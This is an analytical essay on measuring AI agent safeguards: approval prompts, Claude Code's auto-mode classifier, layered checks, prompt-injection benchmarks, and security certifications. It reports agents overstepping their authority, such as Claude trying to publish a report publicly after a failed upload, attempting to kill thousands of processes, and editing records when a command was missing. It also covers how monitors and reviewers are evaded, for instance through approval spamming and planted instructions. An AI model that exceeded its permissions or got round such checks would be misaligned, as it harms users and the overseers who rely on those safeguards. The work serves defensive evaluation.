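protection = share of cases covered × share in which it is switched on × catch rate

A case is one dangerous action. The safeguard covers a case if it checks that kind of action, so a prompt that appears only before shell commands doesn't cover a harmful e-mail.

Figures from Anthropic allow a rough calculation for the approval prompts in Claude Code. Suppose that the prompts cover every dangerous action. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off, which leaves 75%, and the testers in Anthropic's approval study blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw:

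1 × 0.75 × 0.136 ≈ 0.10

The prompts would stop about 10% of dangerous actions. On paper, a system that asks a person before every dangerous action stops 100%.

The most important assumption in this calculation is that dangerous actions are equally common in sessions with and without prompts. If they are three times as common in sessions without prompts, half of all dangerous actions happen there and the figure falls to 6.8%. If they are a third as common, the figure rises to 12.2%. Both are believable, because some people switch the prompts off when they are working in a disposable copy where nothing can go badly wrong, and others do so because they are in a hurry.

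The 75% is probably too high, because the sessions that didn't start with the prompts off include some in auto mode, and users can also change modes partway through. Assuming full coverage is also too generous. If users' own rules let half of the dangerous commands run without a prompt, 10% becomes 5%.

The catch rate depends on when in a session dangerous actions occur. If most occur late in long sessions, when testers blocked about 5% of them, the prompts stop only about 4%. The formula also assumes that the agent stops after a refusal, but it may try another way. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked that attempt, but a tired person might have approved it.

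Most of these corrections lower the figure. The main one that could raise it is for the testers guarding code that wasn't theirs, since real users may guard their own code more carefully. If real users were as alert as the players of the browser game, who caught about 66%, the prompts would stop about half of dangerous actions, and no reasonable choice of numbers brings that close to 100%.

The formula is more useful for comparing remedies than for producing a precise number. Suppose the classifier, which caught 89% of the same commands, replaces the prompts wherever they are on, while a quarter of sessions still run with no check. Protection rises from 10% to 67%. Making the classifier perfect would then add only 8 percentage points, but extending it as it is to the remaining sessions would add 22. A company that measures only its classifier's catch rate will tend to work on improving the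 classifier, even when extending it to more sessions would add more protection.

The period matters here too. The 10% describes Claude Code as it was before the change of default in the middle of August 2026.

### Two safeguards on the same commands

A second safeguard can only help with the actions that the first one misses. Its average performance is therefore the wrong number to use, and the calculation needs its miss rate on those particular actions:

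overall miss rate = miss rate of A × miss rate of B on what A missed × miss rate of C on what A and B missed …

People often use each safeguard's ordinary miss rate instead. This is correct only if the safeguards are independent, meaning that an action that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

Anthropic's study is unusual because it allows a check of this assumption. Subtraction fills in the counts that the company didn't publish:

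| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier, a person, or both blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone blocked 89.0%, so adding a person raises the block rate by about half a percentage point. The formula gives the same result. The classifier missed 11.0% of commands and people missed 94.8% of those, so both missed 10.4%.

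The two checks both missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 expected if they were independent. People blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 6 of the 116 (5.2%) that it missed. With only six blocked, the true rate for missed commands could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A bigger concern is that most of the 116 may have been copies of one or two commands, in which case the result applies only to those commands.

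The overlap most likely exists because some dangerous commands look ordinary. The browser game's `npm run analyze` fooled most players, and it might well fool a classifier that relied on the command's name.

Dependence makes little difference to the total here. Independent checks would have caught 90.5% instead of 89.6%, because the testers weren't catching much. Dependence matters far more when both safeguards are good. Two independent checks that each miss 10% will together miss 1%. If the second misses half of what gets past the first, they will together miss 5%, and an engineer who multiplied the two published miss rates would promise the customer a failure rate one-fifth of the actual one.

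The table also can't show how well a person and a classifier would work together, because Anthropic tested them separately on the same commands and the testers never saw the classifier's verdicts. People who know that a classifier is also checking the commands might be less careful, or they might be more careful because they see fewer prompts.

The way a product connects its safeguards can matter more than their catch rates. The 89.6% assumes that either check can stop a command. If a person could overrule every block, and behaved as the testers did, only the 137 commands that both rejected would be stopped, which is 13%. Auto mode lets users overrule some blocks. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and the agent sometimes asks the user for permission after a single block. Someone who knows the classifier objected would presumably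 be more careful than a tester who saw an unexplained prompt, so 13% is a worst case. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, and a user who insists on one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Guards, alarms and response time

None of this arithmetic includes time, although an alarm that reaches a guard after the thief has left is useless. Engineers who protect nuclear sites have had a way of calculating this since the 1970s. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, described a method simple enough for a hand-held programmable calculator, whose name stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. The standard measure for a guarded site is now:

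system effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means that enough guards arrive before the intruders finish. Neutralisation means that the guards then win, by capturing, killing or driving off the intruders. *EASI Model*, an appendix to Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook on physical protection, covers interruption and defines it as the chance that the guards receive the alarm while they still have time to respond.

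People affect the calculation at several points. *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* (Gordon and Wyss, 2005) states that detection requires a working sensor, a signal that reaches the alarm station, and a correct assessment by the guards. If a security officer ignores the alarm, the intruder counts as undetected. The American cash machine modules whose warnings reached nobody would have scored zero on this measure, however good their sensors were.

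Snell (2014), in slides for Sandia, works through a site where guards need 70 seconds to respond. Intruders have a 35% chance of setting off an alarm at the fence, 75% on the way into the inner area, and 50% at the target itself. Sabotaging the target takes only 50 seconds, so an alarm there comes too late, and Snell leaves it out. The probability of interruption is the chance that at least one of the other two alarms works:

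1 − (0.65 × 0.25) ≈ 0.84

A perfect sensor at the target would not improve this figure. If the guards took 145 seconds instead of 70, the alarm at the inner area would also come too late, and the probability would fall from 84% to 35% with the same sensors.

Guards must arrive in time and also defeat the intruders. In another of Snell's examples, ten guards facing seven intruders win 90% of the time, so with a 71% chance of interrupting the intruders, the system's effectiveness is 0.71 × 0.9, or 64%. Four guards facing seven intruders win only 6% of the time, so the system is 6% effective even if they are certain to arrive in time. Snell counts only guards who are as well equipped as the intruders and who fight, which may be fewer than the number on the rota.

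Sandia National Laboratories says that the probabilities of interruption and neutralisation must describe the same attack to be multiplied. The two depend on each other, because a late alarm makes the guards less likely to arrive in time and may also leave them worse placed to win. Sandia uses the term "now-discredited" for the method of calculating interruption with one model and neutralisation with a separate, crude one, then multiplying the results. The course still used this method in its exercises, because proper simulations would have taken too long.

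Snell's more general version gives each opportunity for detection its own probabilities of interruption and neutralisation. In an example with five such opportunities, the result is 56%. The third alarm gives the guards an even chance of arriving in time. The simple formula has to treat that alarm as either in time, which would give 77%, or too late, which would give 37%.

Planners use the figure for the weakest path as the figure for the whole site, since they assume that a competent attacker will take that path. Gordon and Wyss compared this approach with averaging. They imagined a hacker who disables some alarms over a network before an accomplice walks in. The averaging method blended the possible outcomes by scaling each alarm's performance by the chance that the network's defences would hold. The other method calculated every route separately. They preferred the separate calculations,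 which showed the route an attacker would choose.

They also had trouble accounting for dependence between safeguards. They made up a formula for the difficulty of breaking into two networks, but had to replace it because, for some values, it made breaking into both easier than breaking into the harder one alone. Made-up figures for how safeguards interact can produce nonsense even when each safeguard's own figure is sensible.

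The 10% estimate for Claude Code's approval prompts is an average of the kind that Gordon and Wyss rejected. It is a fair estimate for accidents and for hostile text planted where any agent might read it, because neither depends on how a particular user has set up the agent. But an adaptive attacker who knows that one company's programmers work with the prompts off can target those programmers, and the prompts then provide no protection.

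The comparison between prompts and alerts depends on how quickly people respond. An agent can e-mail a file in a second or two, so a person who checks alerts every ten minutes can't interrupt it. They have a better chance of stopping slower damage. During one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier blocked the commands before they ran. Without that block, an alert might still have saved some of the jobs if somebody had read it quickly.

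An approval prompt makes the agent wait for an answer, so it doesn't matter how slowly the person responds. In the terms used for guarded sites, interruption is certain whenever the prompt appears, but neutralisation is weak because the person usually approves the attacker's action.

### Two models of the person who approves

Two recent papers on agent security build a human approver into their calculations, and they make very different assumptions about that person.

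*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) addresses approval prompts that misdescribe the action the user is approving. Suppose a user asks a web-browsing agent to save a bank transfer as a draft, but the page's "Save draft" button actually sends 5,000 to a criminal's account. An ordinary prompt takes its wording from the button, so the user sees nothing wrong. The paper's software instead reads the recipient and amount from the form the browser is about to submit, and displays them outside the web page, where the page can't alter them. Just before the form is submitted, it also checks that they still match what the user approved.

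They tested this in a working browser with several language models. Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials with no approval step, in 72% with ordinary prompts and in none with the new card. The card only slightly reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, from 80% without any approval step to 78%.

A program played the user in place of a person. With the new card, it refused every action that the software had marked as high risk, but with ordinary prompts it approved anything with a harmless-looking label. Irshad and colleagues say that they did not measure a human catch rate, and that a distracted or habituated user "would weaken every arm" of the experiment. The zero therefore shows only that the software gave a diligent user enough information to refuse every attack.

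The same experiment can also give an estimate for a less diligent user. With the card in place, the agents still reached the harmful step in 76% of the attack trials. If users refused only 13.6% of those steps, as Anthropic's testers did, about 66% of attacks would succeed instead of none. That difference comes entirely from the assumption about the user. The 66% estimate is too pessimistic, because the last-moment check stops some attacks without the user's help, and a card with a risk warning should get more attention than a line of code.

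Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, make the reviewer's fatigue a number that they can vary. In their simulation, the reviewer's catch rate is:

0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

L is the average number of harmless requests the reviewer must answer per task, and k is the number of the attacker's earlier attempts plus the earlier requests in the same episode. In one set-up, L is 0.57, and the reviewer catches 75% of dangerous actions at first, 36% when k is 10, and 12% when k is 25. An attacker can exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests, which the researchers call approval spamming.

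The harm score for each attack runs from 0 to 10, where 3 is writing a false file and 10 is sending out confidential data. In the worst case considered, where the attacker fully controls the model, a separate program with fixed rules keeps the average harm down to 0.69 by permitting only the actions that a task needs. The attacks that get past it mostly use permitted actions with bad content, such as a false report or an e-mail containing a phishing link.

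Adding a person to approve the most severe actions changed nothing, because the program had already blocked all of them. Having the same reviewer also check less severe actions, once the agent had read untrusted text, cut the average harm to 0.26. The reviewer helped only when covering what the program missed. This is another example of the conditional miss rate, here with a second layer that can do something the first can't.

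The residual harm then rose with the reviewer's fatigue, from 0.11 with no fatigue and no effect from spamming to 0.39 with strong versions of both. Even the exhausted reviewer was better than none, as long as the program stopped the severe actions.

When the reviewer worked without the program, severe actions got through in every episode, and in 92.6% of episodes even when the reviewer never tired. This is because even a high catch rate for single attempts leaves a large chance that one of many attempts will get through. Someone who catches 90% of dangerous requests, judging each independently, has a 93% chance of missing at least one in 25 attempts. Similarly, a software check that catches 89% will miss at least one of ten different attempts about 69% of the time, if the results are independent.

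Limiting the number of requests helps more than a better reviewer would. When the software refused every request after the first in an episode, severe actions got past the unaided reviewer in 17.3% of episodes instead of all of them. The agent completed 95.4% of harmless tasks, down from 99.5%. A limit of eight requests had almost no benefit.

Aljumaily and colleagues tested their fixed-rule programs with real language models, but they simulated the reviewer entirely and chose the numbers themselves. They had also assumed that a model would obey planted instructions more often as the attacks got stronger, but when they checked, a small real model obeyed 50% of the time at the middle of their scale and hardly ever at the top. Nobody has checked the fatigue formula in the same way. Its starting value of 90% is about five times what Anthropic's testers managed early in a session, so for people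 like them the simulation probably understates the harm.

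## What does a test of the model say about the deployed system?

Catch rates and attack success rates for the software parts of a deployed system usually come from laboratory tests of a model. The model may run an agent or serve as a safeguard, such as the classifier in Claude Code.

### The case for model tests

Model tests are cheap to run. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an agent through 127 sessions in just over six hours and paid $16.09 to use the model. Designing the tasks presumably cost far more, but they published their code, so anyone can repeat the test for about $16. By comparison, Anthropic had to hire 1,053 people to measure one catch rate for human reviewers.

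Tests also give researchers more control than they could have in a working office. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 69 small tasks in software administration and phrased each one in 32 ways. The files and the correct action stayed the same, so the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the wording. Agents changed the wrong item much more often when a request was vague about which one to change, but they were barely more hesitant when the wording indicated that the action would affect a shared or live system. It would be hard to separate these two effects by watching programmers at work, where the vagueness of requests and the risk to systems vary along with everything else.

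The agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and product. These rates aren't a forecast for ordinary work, because only one of the 32 wordings was fully explicit and the agents ran without approval prompts.

A company can also test a model before release, when a weakness hasn't yet hurt anyone. It can measure a system in operation only after people have started using it.

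The strongest argument for testing models is that a weak model leaves more attacks for the other safeguards to stop. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios against several agents, ten times each. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access to the computer, and 5.83% of the time when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. Against Anthropic's latest models, they succeeded 0.09% of the time on average with the permission checks off, and never with auto mode on. The choice of model made a bigger difference than the reviewer. Anthropic's models left auto mode almost nothing to stop, so the 0% success rate is better evidence for the models than for auto mode.

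Anthropic paid for this comparison with a competitor and published it while promoting auto mode. However, Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and had developed the attacks against an older Claude model that wasn't in the comparison. Making 720 attempts at 72 scenarios is much less informative than trying 720 different attacks. Even with no successes, attacks might work in about 4% of similar scenarios. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker would keep changing them. Willison, who had publicly predicted a coding-agent security disaster in 2026, wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong.

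### One classifier, many miss rates

Several groups have tested the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode and got very different results, partly because the classifier checks only some of the agent's actions. The agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without a check. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go through the classifier's two stages. The first stage is fast and errs on the side of blocking, and the slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged.

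Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. They don't receive the agent's explanations, which could be persuasive but misleading, or the web pages and files it has read, which could contain planted instructions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for an early version of the classifier, from March 2026. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised. It blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary sessions.

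The miss rates partly result from a design choice. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the real overreaching actions and 1.8% of the leaks, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic added the second stage to remove most of these false alarms and accepted more misses as a result.

The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from real work, but it is based on only 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overreaching action that nobody noticed. If people and the classifier tend to miss the same actions, as the study of paid testers suggested, the true miss rate is higher.

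In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji and colleagues tested this kind of judgement directly. They wrote 128 requests to delete old versions of code, cancel computing jobs, restart faulty services or delete stored files. Each test environment contained items the user had authorised the agent to change and similar items it had to leave alone. Some requests named the exact item, and others only hinted that something needed attention. A fixed rule determined what the user had authorised.

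Across the 128 scenarios, the agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them exceeded its authority. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

Of the 142 unsafe actions, 51 never reached the classifier because they were edits to files in the project folder. The classifier saw the other 91 and missed 64 of them, or 70.3%. Multiplying coverage by catch rate gives the protection in this test:

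(91 / 142) × (27 / 91) ≈ 0.64 × 0.30 ≈ 0.19

Even a perfect classifier would have stopped only 64% of the unsafe actions, because it would never have seen the rest.

The 51 edits result partly from the test environment. Nearly all of them came from tasks that involved deleting stored files. The environment kept its record of those files in the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it edited the record instead. Many companies don't keep live records where an agent can edit them so easily. Without the deletion tasks, the overall miss rate would be 64%, still far above 17%.

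The classifier's false alarms are more worrying. It blocked 22 of the 69 permissible actions it checked (31.9%) and 29.7% of the unsafe ones, so overall it was no more likely to block an action that exceeded the user's instructions than one that followed them. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a difference of four tasks.

Another Claude model labelled the actions as safe or unsafe, using the fixed rule. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44, so labelling errors probably can't explain such a high miss rate. But the labels don't measure severity, so a miss counts the same whether the action was cancelling a colleague's job or destroying a live database.

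Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier differently, by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week exercise with Anthropic. Apollo then gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

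This total includes attacks that Anthropic had seen while making the changes. The better evidence comes from a separate set that Apollo kept to itself. On those attacks, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of this set too, the new miss rate would be:

(0.12 × 0.5) + (0.88 × 0.02) ≈ 0.078

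The improvement therefore seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks. But the comparison uses the same attacks before and after the change, so it doesn't show what Apollo could have achieved by designing new ones against the stronger version, as an adaptive attacker would. Anthropic also warns that the 7% isn't the miss rate on real work, because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

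| What the test sampled | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overreaching actions that somebody noticed | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, before and after strengthening | Not published | 12%, then 7% |
| Unsafe actions in ambiguous tasks | 142 | 81.0% |
| The same, counting only those the classifier saw | 91 | 70.3% |

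These figures don't contradict one another. The classifier changed between some of the tests, but the bigger difference is in what they sampled. A miss rate is an average over the kinds of action in a test, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall miss rate = sum of (share of each kind × miss rate for that kind)

Suppose a classifier misses 5.7% of artificial leaks and 70.3% of unsafe actions in ambiguous tasks. A test with equal numbers of each would give a miss rate of 38%. If ambiguous cases made up only 17.5% of the test, the miss rate would be 17%. Changing the mixture can produce almost any miss rate between 5.7% and 70.3% for the same classifier.

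Ji and colleagues accept that their 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% aren't comparable. They describe the 17% as coming from production traffic, but it is based on 52 selected actions by an agent working for Anthropic's own staff, so it is less representative than that description suggests. Predicting the miss rate at another company would require knowing what kinds of dangerous action occur there and how often, which none of these tests shows.

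Small details of method can matter as much as the mixture. Anthropic doesn't offer the classifier separately, so outsiders have to test it inside Claude Code by getting the agent to propose an action. *Ajar* (2026) reports that auto mode blocked some actions when the researchers placed the request in the agent's background instructions, but allowed every action they tried when they placed the same request in the user's message. This is reasonable for a check on whether the user has authorised something, but a tester who used only the second method would have reported a catch rate of zero.

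The choice of attack affects tests of agents too. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 496 basic tasks involving e-mail, web pages, payments and other tools, plus some harder variations. On average, the models caused harm in 9% of tasks when an attacker had hidden instructions in outside content, and in 62% when an add-on program contained well-disguised malicious code.

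Even the ranking of the models can change with the test. When a user made a fixed set of malicious requests, GPT-5.4 had the best overall score. When another model revised the requests in response to each agent's behaviour, GPT-5.4 dropped to fourth, while two Claude models improved and took the top places. There were only 46 of these tasks, so some of the change in ranking may be due to chance, but a buyer could easily choose a different model depending on which test's results they read.

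### The same model in different software

An agent framework is the software that connects a model to its tools, keeps track of the task and passes results back. In the June 2026 *AgentCanary* study, Li and colleagues ran eight models in three frameworks (OpenClaw, Hermes and NanoClaw), using the same tasks and scoring in each. For most tasks, avoiding harm counted for 60% of the score, recognising the attack for 20%, and completing the user's legitimate task for 20%.

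| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | NanoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 62.3 | 71.7 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.0 | 43.8 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.2 | 51.6 | 58.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 40.4 | 41.7 | 38.0 |
| Average of all eight models | 51.8 | 50.4 | 52.3 |

Individual models' scores depended on the framework, even though the frameworks' averages were almost identical. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score varied by 15.2 points, and it ranked second of the eight models in OpenClaw and seventh in Hermes. GLM-5 scored 9.4 points higher in Hermes than in OpenClaw. No framework was safest for every model, so a company can't correct scores from another framework with a standard adjustment.

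Part of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's low score in Hermes may have little to do with security. Li and colleagues found that the framework's stricter rules for using tools made the model's exploratory attempts fail earlier, leaving more tasks incomplete. A score that combines usefulness and safety can fall when either one does.

They also added three open-source security programs to five models in OpenClaw, one program at a time. Twelve of the 15 combinations improved the overall score, by up to 8 points, and three made it worse. The largest loss, 3.6 points, came from adding a program called SecureClaw to MiniMax-M2.5. Another program, Shield, produced the largest gain with one model and a small loss with another.

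The effect also varied by type of attack. With Shield, the share of tasks in which GLM-5 caused harm fell from 9.4% to 5.0% in one set of prompt-injection tasks, but the share of legitimate work it completed also fell, from 96.1% to 85.1%. When the user was the attacker, the share of tasks ending in harm rose from 30.4% to 43.5%. That increase is six tasks out of 46 and could be chance, but it gives no reason to assume that a program that helps against planted text will also help against malicious users.

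These results also support testing the model. GLM-5 came first and GLM-4.7-Flash last in all three frameworks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.9 with no added protection, while the highest-scoring model with a security program, GLM-5 with ClawKeeper, scored 64.1.

Those two scores average slightly different sets of tasks. GLM-5 without protection scored 64.7 on one set and 61.6 on the other, so the difference in tasks probably shifts the scores by a few points rather than 20. A direct comparison is possible on tasks where an attacker had corrupted the agent's stored memory. Claude Opus 4.6 caused harm in 3.8% of them, compared with 29.8% for GLM-5 with ClawKeeper.

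However, Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge that scored every agent, including itself. Li and colleagues chose it after a small trial in which its judgements were the most stable and the closest to people's. They repeated some tests four times and got similar scores, but repetition can't reveal a consistent bias. The comparison of frameworks is less exposed to this problem because it included no Claude models.

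*AgentCanary* therefore partly supports both sides. A buyer who knows nothing about the eventual set-up should still prefer a model that does well in tests. But the buyer can't assume the score will hold in another framework without testing again. The three frameworks in the study also ran in isolated environments with no real users.

### Weaknesses outside the model

Attackers can sometimes ignore the model. Many McDonald's restaurants screen job applicants through McHire, a website where applicants talk to Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found that they could log in to the system behind the chatbot with the password "123456". According to Claremont Graduate University (2025), the login belonged to a test account abandoned since 2019.

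AI Incident Database's *McDonald’s AI hiring tool’s password ‘123456’ exposed data of 64M applicants* (2025) describes a second flaw, in addition to the password, in an internal interface that gave access to applicants' conversations with Olivia. The flaw was an insecure direct object reference, meaning that a program returns a record to anyone who supplies its identifier, without checking whether they are allowed to see it. Krebs on Security (2025) reports 64 million exposed records, including names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers.

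A red team could have spent months trying to trick Olivia into revealing an applicant's phone number without finding either flaw. Even if the chatbot had refused every time, the records would have been just as exposed. A conventional security test of the website, or a list of accounts no longer in use, would have been much more likely to reveal the problem.

Paradox.ai said the lapse was an isolated incident that did not affect its other customers. But Krebs on Security reported that other recent security breaches had involved the company's employees in Vietnam. One forgotten account may be bad luck, but several lapses would suggest that the company manages access poorly, which no test of its chatbot could measure.

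A missing procedure can be as damaging as a bad password. In 2026, Meta's support agent lacked a check that a human employee would have made. Staff often have unwritten habits, such as asking a colleague about an odd request. When a company replaces staff with an agent, those habits disappear unless somebody builds them into the new system. A test of the model will reveal a missing check only if the test's designer thought of it, because an agent can follow all its instructions correctly even if a necessary one is missing.

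### What changes when people use the model

People can also get much worse results from a model than it achieves alone, even when nobody is attacking it. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford showed this with medical advice. They gave nearly 1,300 people in Britain written descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models, chosen at random, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

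Given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in under 35% of cases, no better than participants who didn't use them.

The models evidently had most of the necessary medical knowledge, but participants had trouble drawing on it in conversation. They often left out important symptoms because they didn't know which details mattered. The models sometimes suggested the right condition alongside wrong ones, leaving participants to choose. A test that gives the model a full description and grades its answer removes both difficulties.

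When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with another language model playing the patient, the results didn't predict how real people would do. This is another reason for caution about agent security tests in which a program plays the person approving actions, as in the experiment by Irshad and colleagues.

The experiment is a limited guide to current systems. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer answers. The participants were also only imagining an illness, and a person in pain might describe the symptoms more fully or might panic and leave more out. A newer model's higher score on medical questions wouldn't show whether the gap has closed, because the older models already scored about 95% when tested alone.

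## What do checklists, certificates and audits show?

Most security checklists have an entry on unused accounts, so a compliance assessment might have caught the one behind the McDonald's hiring chatbot. Assessments differ in how much evidence they collect that the listed measures not only exist but also work.

### What an assessor examines

An assessment begins by defining which products, offices and suppliers it covers. The company usually proposes this scope and may leave out the system a customer cares about. The assessor then needs a list of required measures, which auditors call controls. Sometimes the company writes this list itself. For each control, the assessor collects evidence, such as a written policy, a screenshot of a setting, an interview or a sample of records. Finally, the assessor writes a report or issues a certificate.

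American business customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls. According to TechInformed, the controls may concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. For a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated over a period, typically three months to a year.

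Suppose a company promises to close the accounts of employees who leave. For a Type I report, the accountant reads the procedure and checks that somebody is responsible for it. For a Type II report, the accountant also picks some of the people who left during the period and looks up when the company closed their accounts. If the company forgets 5% of leavers, a sample of 25 has a 28% chance of containing no forgotten account:

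0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

A Type II report is still much better evidence than a Type I report. But a control has "operated" if the company did what its own description promised, which may not stop harm. For example, the description might promise that an employee approves every command before an AI agent runs it. An accountant who samples 25 commands and finds a recorded approval for each would report no exceptions. Anthropic's paid testers would have passed this check while approving most of the dangerous commands they saw. The accountant would notice the problem only by planting a dangerous command, or if the company had promised to catch a certain share of dangerous commands.

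ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company must identify the risks of its AI systems, consider the systems' effects on people, choose measures and set objectives. It must also justify leaving out any of the 38 controls the standard lists. An outside certification body audits these arrangements at the start and then every year. The standard sets no minimum catch rate for any safeguard, so a company could be certified even if its agents were easy to attack, provided it had assessed that risk, decided to accept it and kept the records.

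The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme is more specific, covering firewalls, secure settings, access to accounts, protection from malicious software, and security updates. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), carried out by a consultancy for the British science ministry, describes two levels. At the basic level, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an assessor reviews the answers. At the Plus level, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's machines. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, thought it already met about 90% of the requirements when it filled in the questionnaire. When it moved up to Plus, the outside assessor found things that were not quite right.

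| Assessment | Main evidence | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | The organisation's own answers | When it answers; the certificate lasts a year |
| Cyber Essentials Plus | The same, plus tests on a sample of machines | When the assessor tests |
| SOC 2 Type I | Documents and settings | One date |
| SOC 2 Type II | The same, plus samples of records | Usually three to twelve months |
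| ISO/IEC 42001 | Records of how the organisation manages AI | A first audit, then yearly visits |

A certificate for good security management doesn't guarantee basic protection. DSIT's consultants surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO/IEC 27001, an older certificate of the same kind for information security, but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials requirements. Most organisations that get Cyber Essentials choose the cheaper basic certificate over Plus. According to UK government figures, assessors issued 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates in the year to June 2025.

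### Why use a list at all?

Few organisations have anyone who could design a security test, but even a small town's council can work through a short list. Researchers at Indiana University built an assessment for such users, the local governments in their state. CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* explains that they couldn't adopt any existing standard whole because they needed one that the councils could carry out. In Britain, 72% of the organisations that had never held Cyber Essentials told the consultants they used no other security scheme or standard. Such organisations need a minimum level of protection more than they need a precise measurement.

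A list also lets people avoid a mistake without understanding it. The London bank that wrote encrypted PINs on its cards could have prevented the fraud by following a one-line rule to tie each PIN to its account number, even if nobody there had worked out the attack.

Lists are also good at exposing what is missing, including gaps that no attack on a model would reveal, such as the lack of a plan for responding to one. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) compared the voluntary promises that leading AI companies made in July 2023 with frameworks adapted from cybersecurity. It found that the promises left a lot of room for improvement in governance, in reviews before release, and in monitoring and incident response afterwards.

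It is hard to choose what goes on the list. Ee and colleagues note that one American government catalogue contains about 1,000 security controls, and they recommend a similar one for AI. They acknowledge that such a list makes it hard to decide what to do first or to tell whether it covers the threats. An organisation with limited staff would need to know which controls make the most difference, and that requires evidence about outcomes.

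### Do certified organisations have fewer incidents?

The main evidence about outcomes for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Annual Review 2022* reported that certified small and medium-sized businesses were 60% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The centre's next review put the reduction at 80%, using claims from 2022 and comparing certified organisations with uncertified ones that held the same policy. By October 2024 the figure was 92%. The cybersecurity minister said that month that the UK government could now prove the scheme worked, and a UK government campaign in 2026 made the same claim.

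The figures suggest that certified organisations claim less, but they can't prove that certification is the reason, because the organisations that seek it differ from those that don't. Users of the scheme rated their worry about cyber attacks at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never certified. They also thought they would very probably have put the controls in place without the scheme. But 35% said they first certified mainly because a government contract required it. This reduces the bias from cautious organisations volunteering, though firms that win government contracts may be better run in other ways.

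The insurance itself may distort the comparison by making certified organisations less likely to claim than uncertified ones, even if certification prevents no attacks. According to NCSC's account of the scheme's first decade, the data come from the provider of a free policy that accompanies certification. To get the policy, an organisation must have a turnover under £20 million and certify all of its operations. Uncertified holders of the same policy presumably had to buy it, and people who buy insurance often have reason to expect trouble. Certified organisations may forget that they have the free policy, which covers only £25,000. Some of those interviewed already had better insurance and might claim on that instead.

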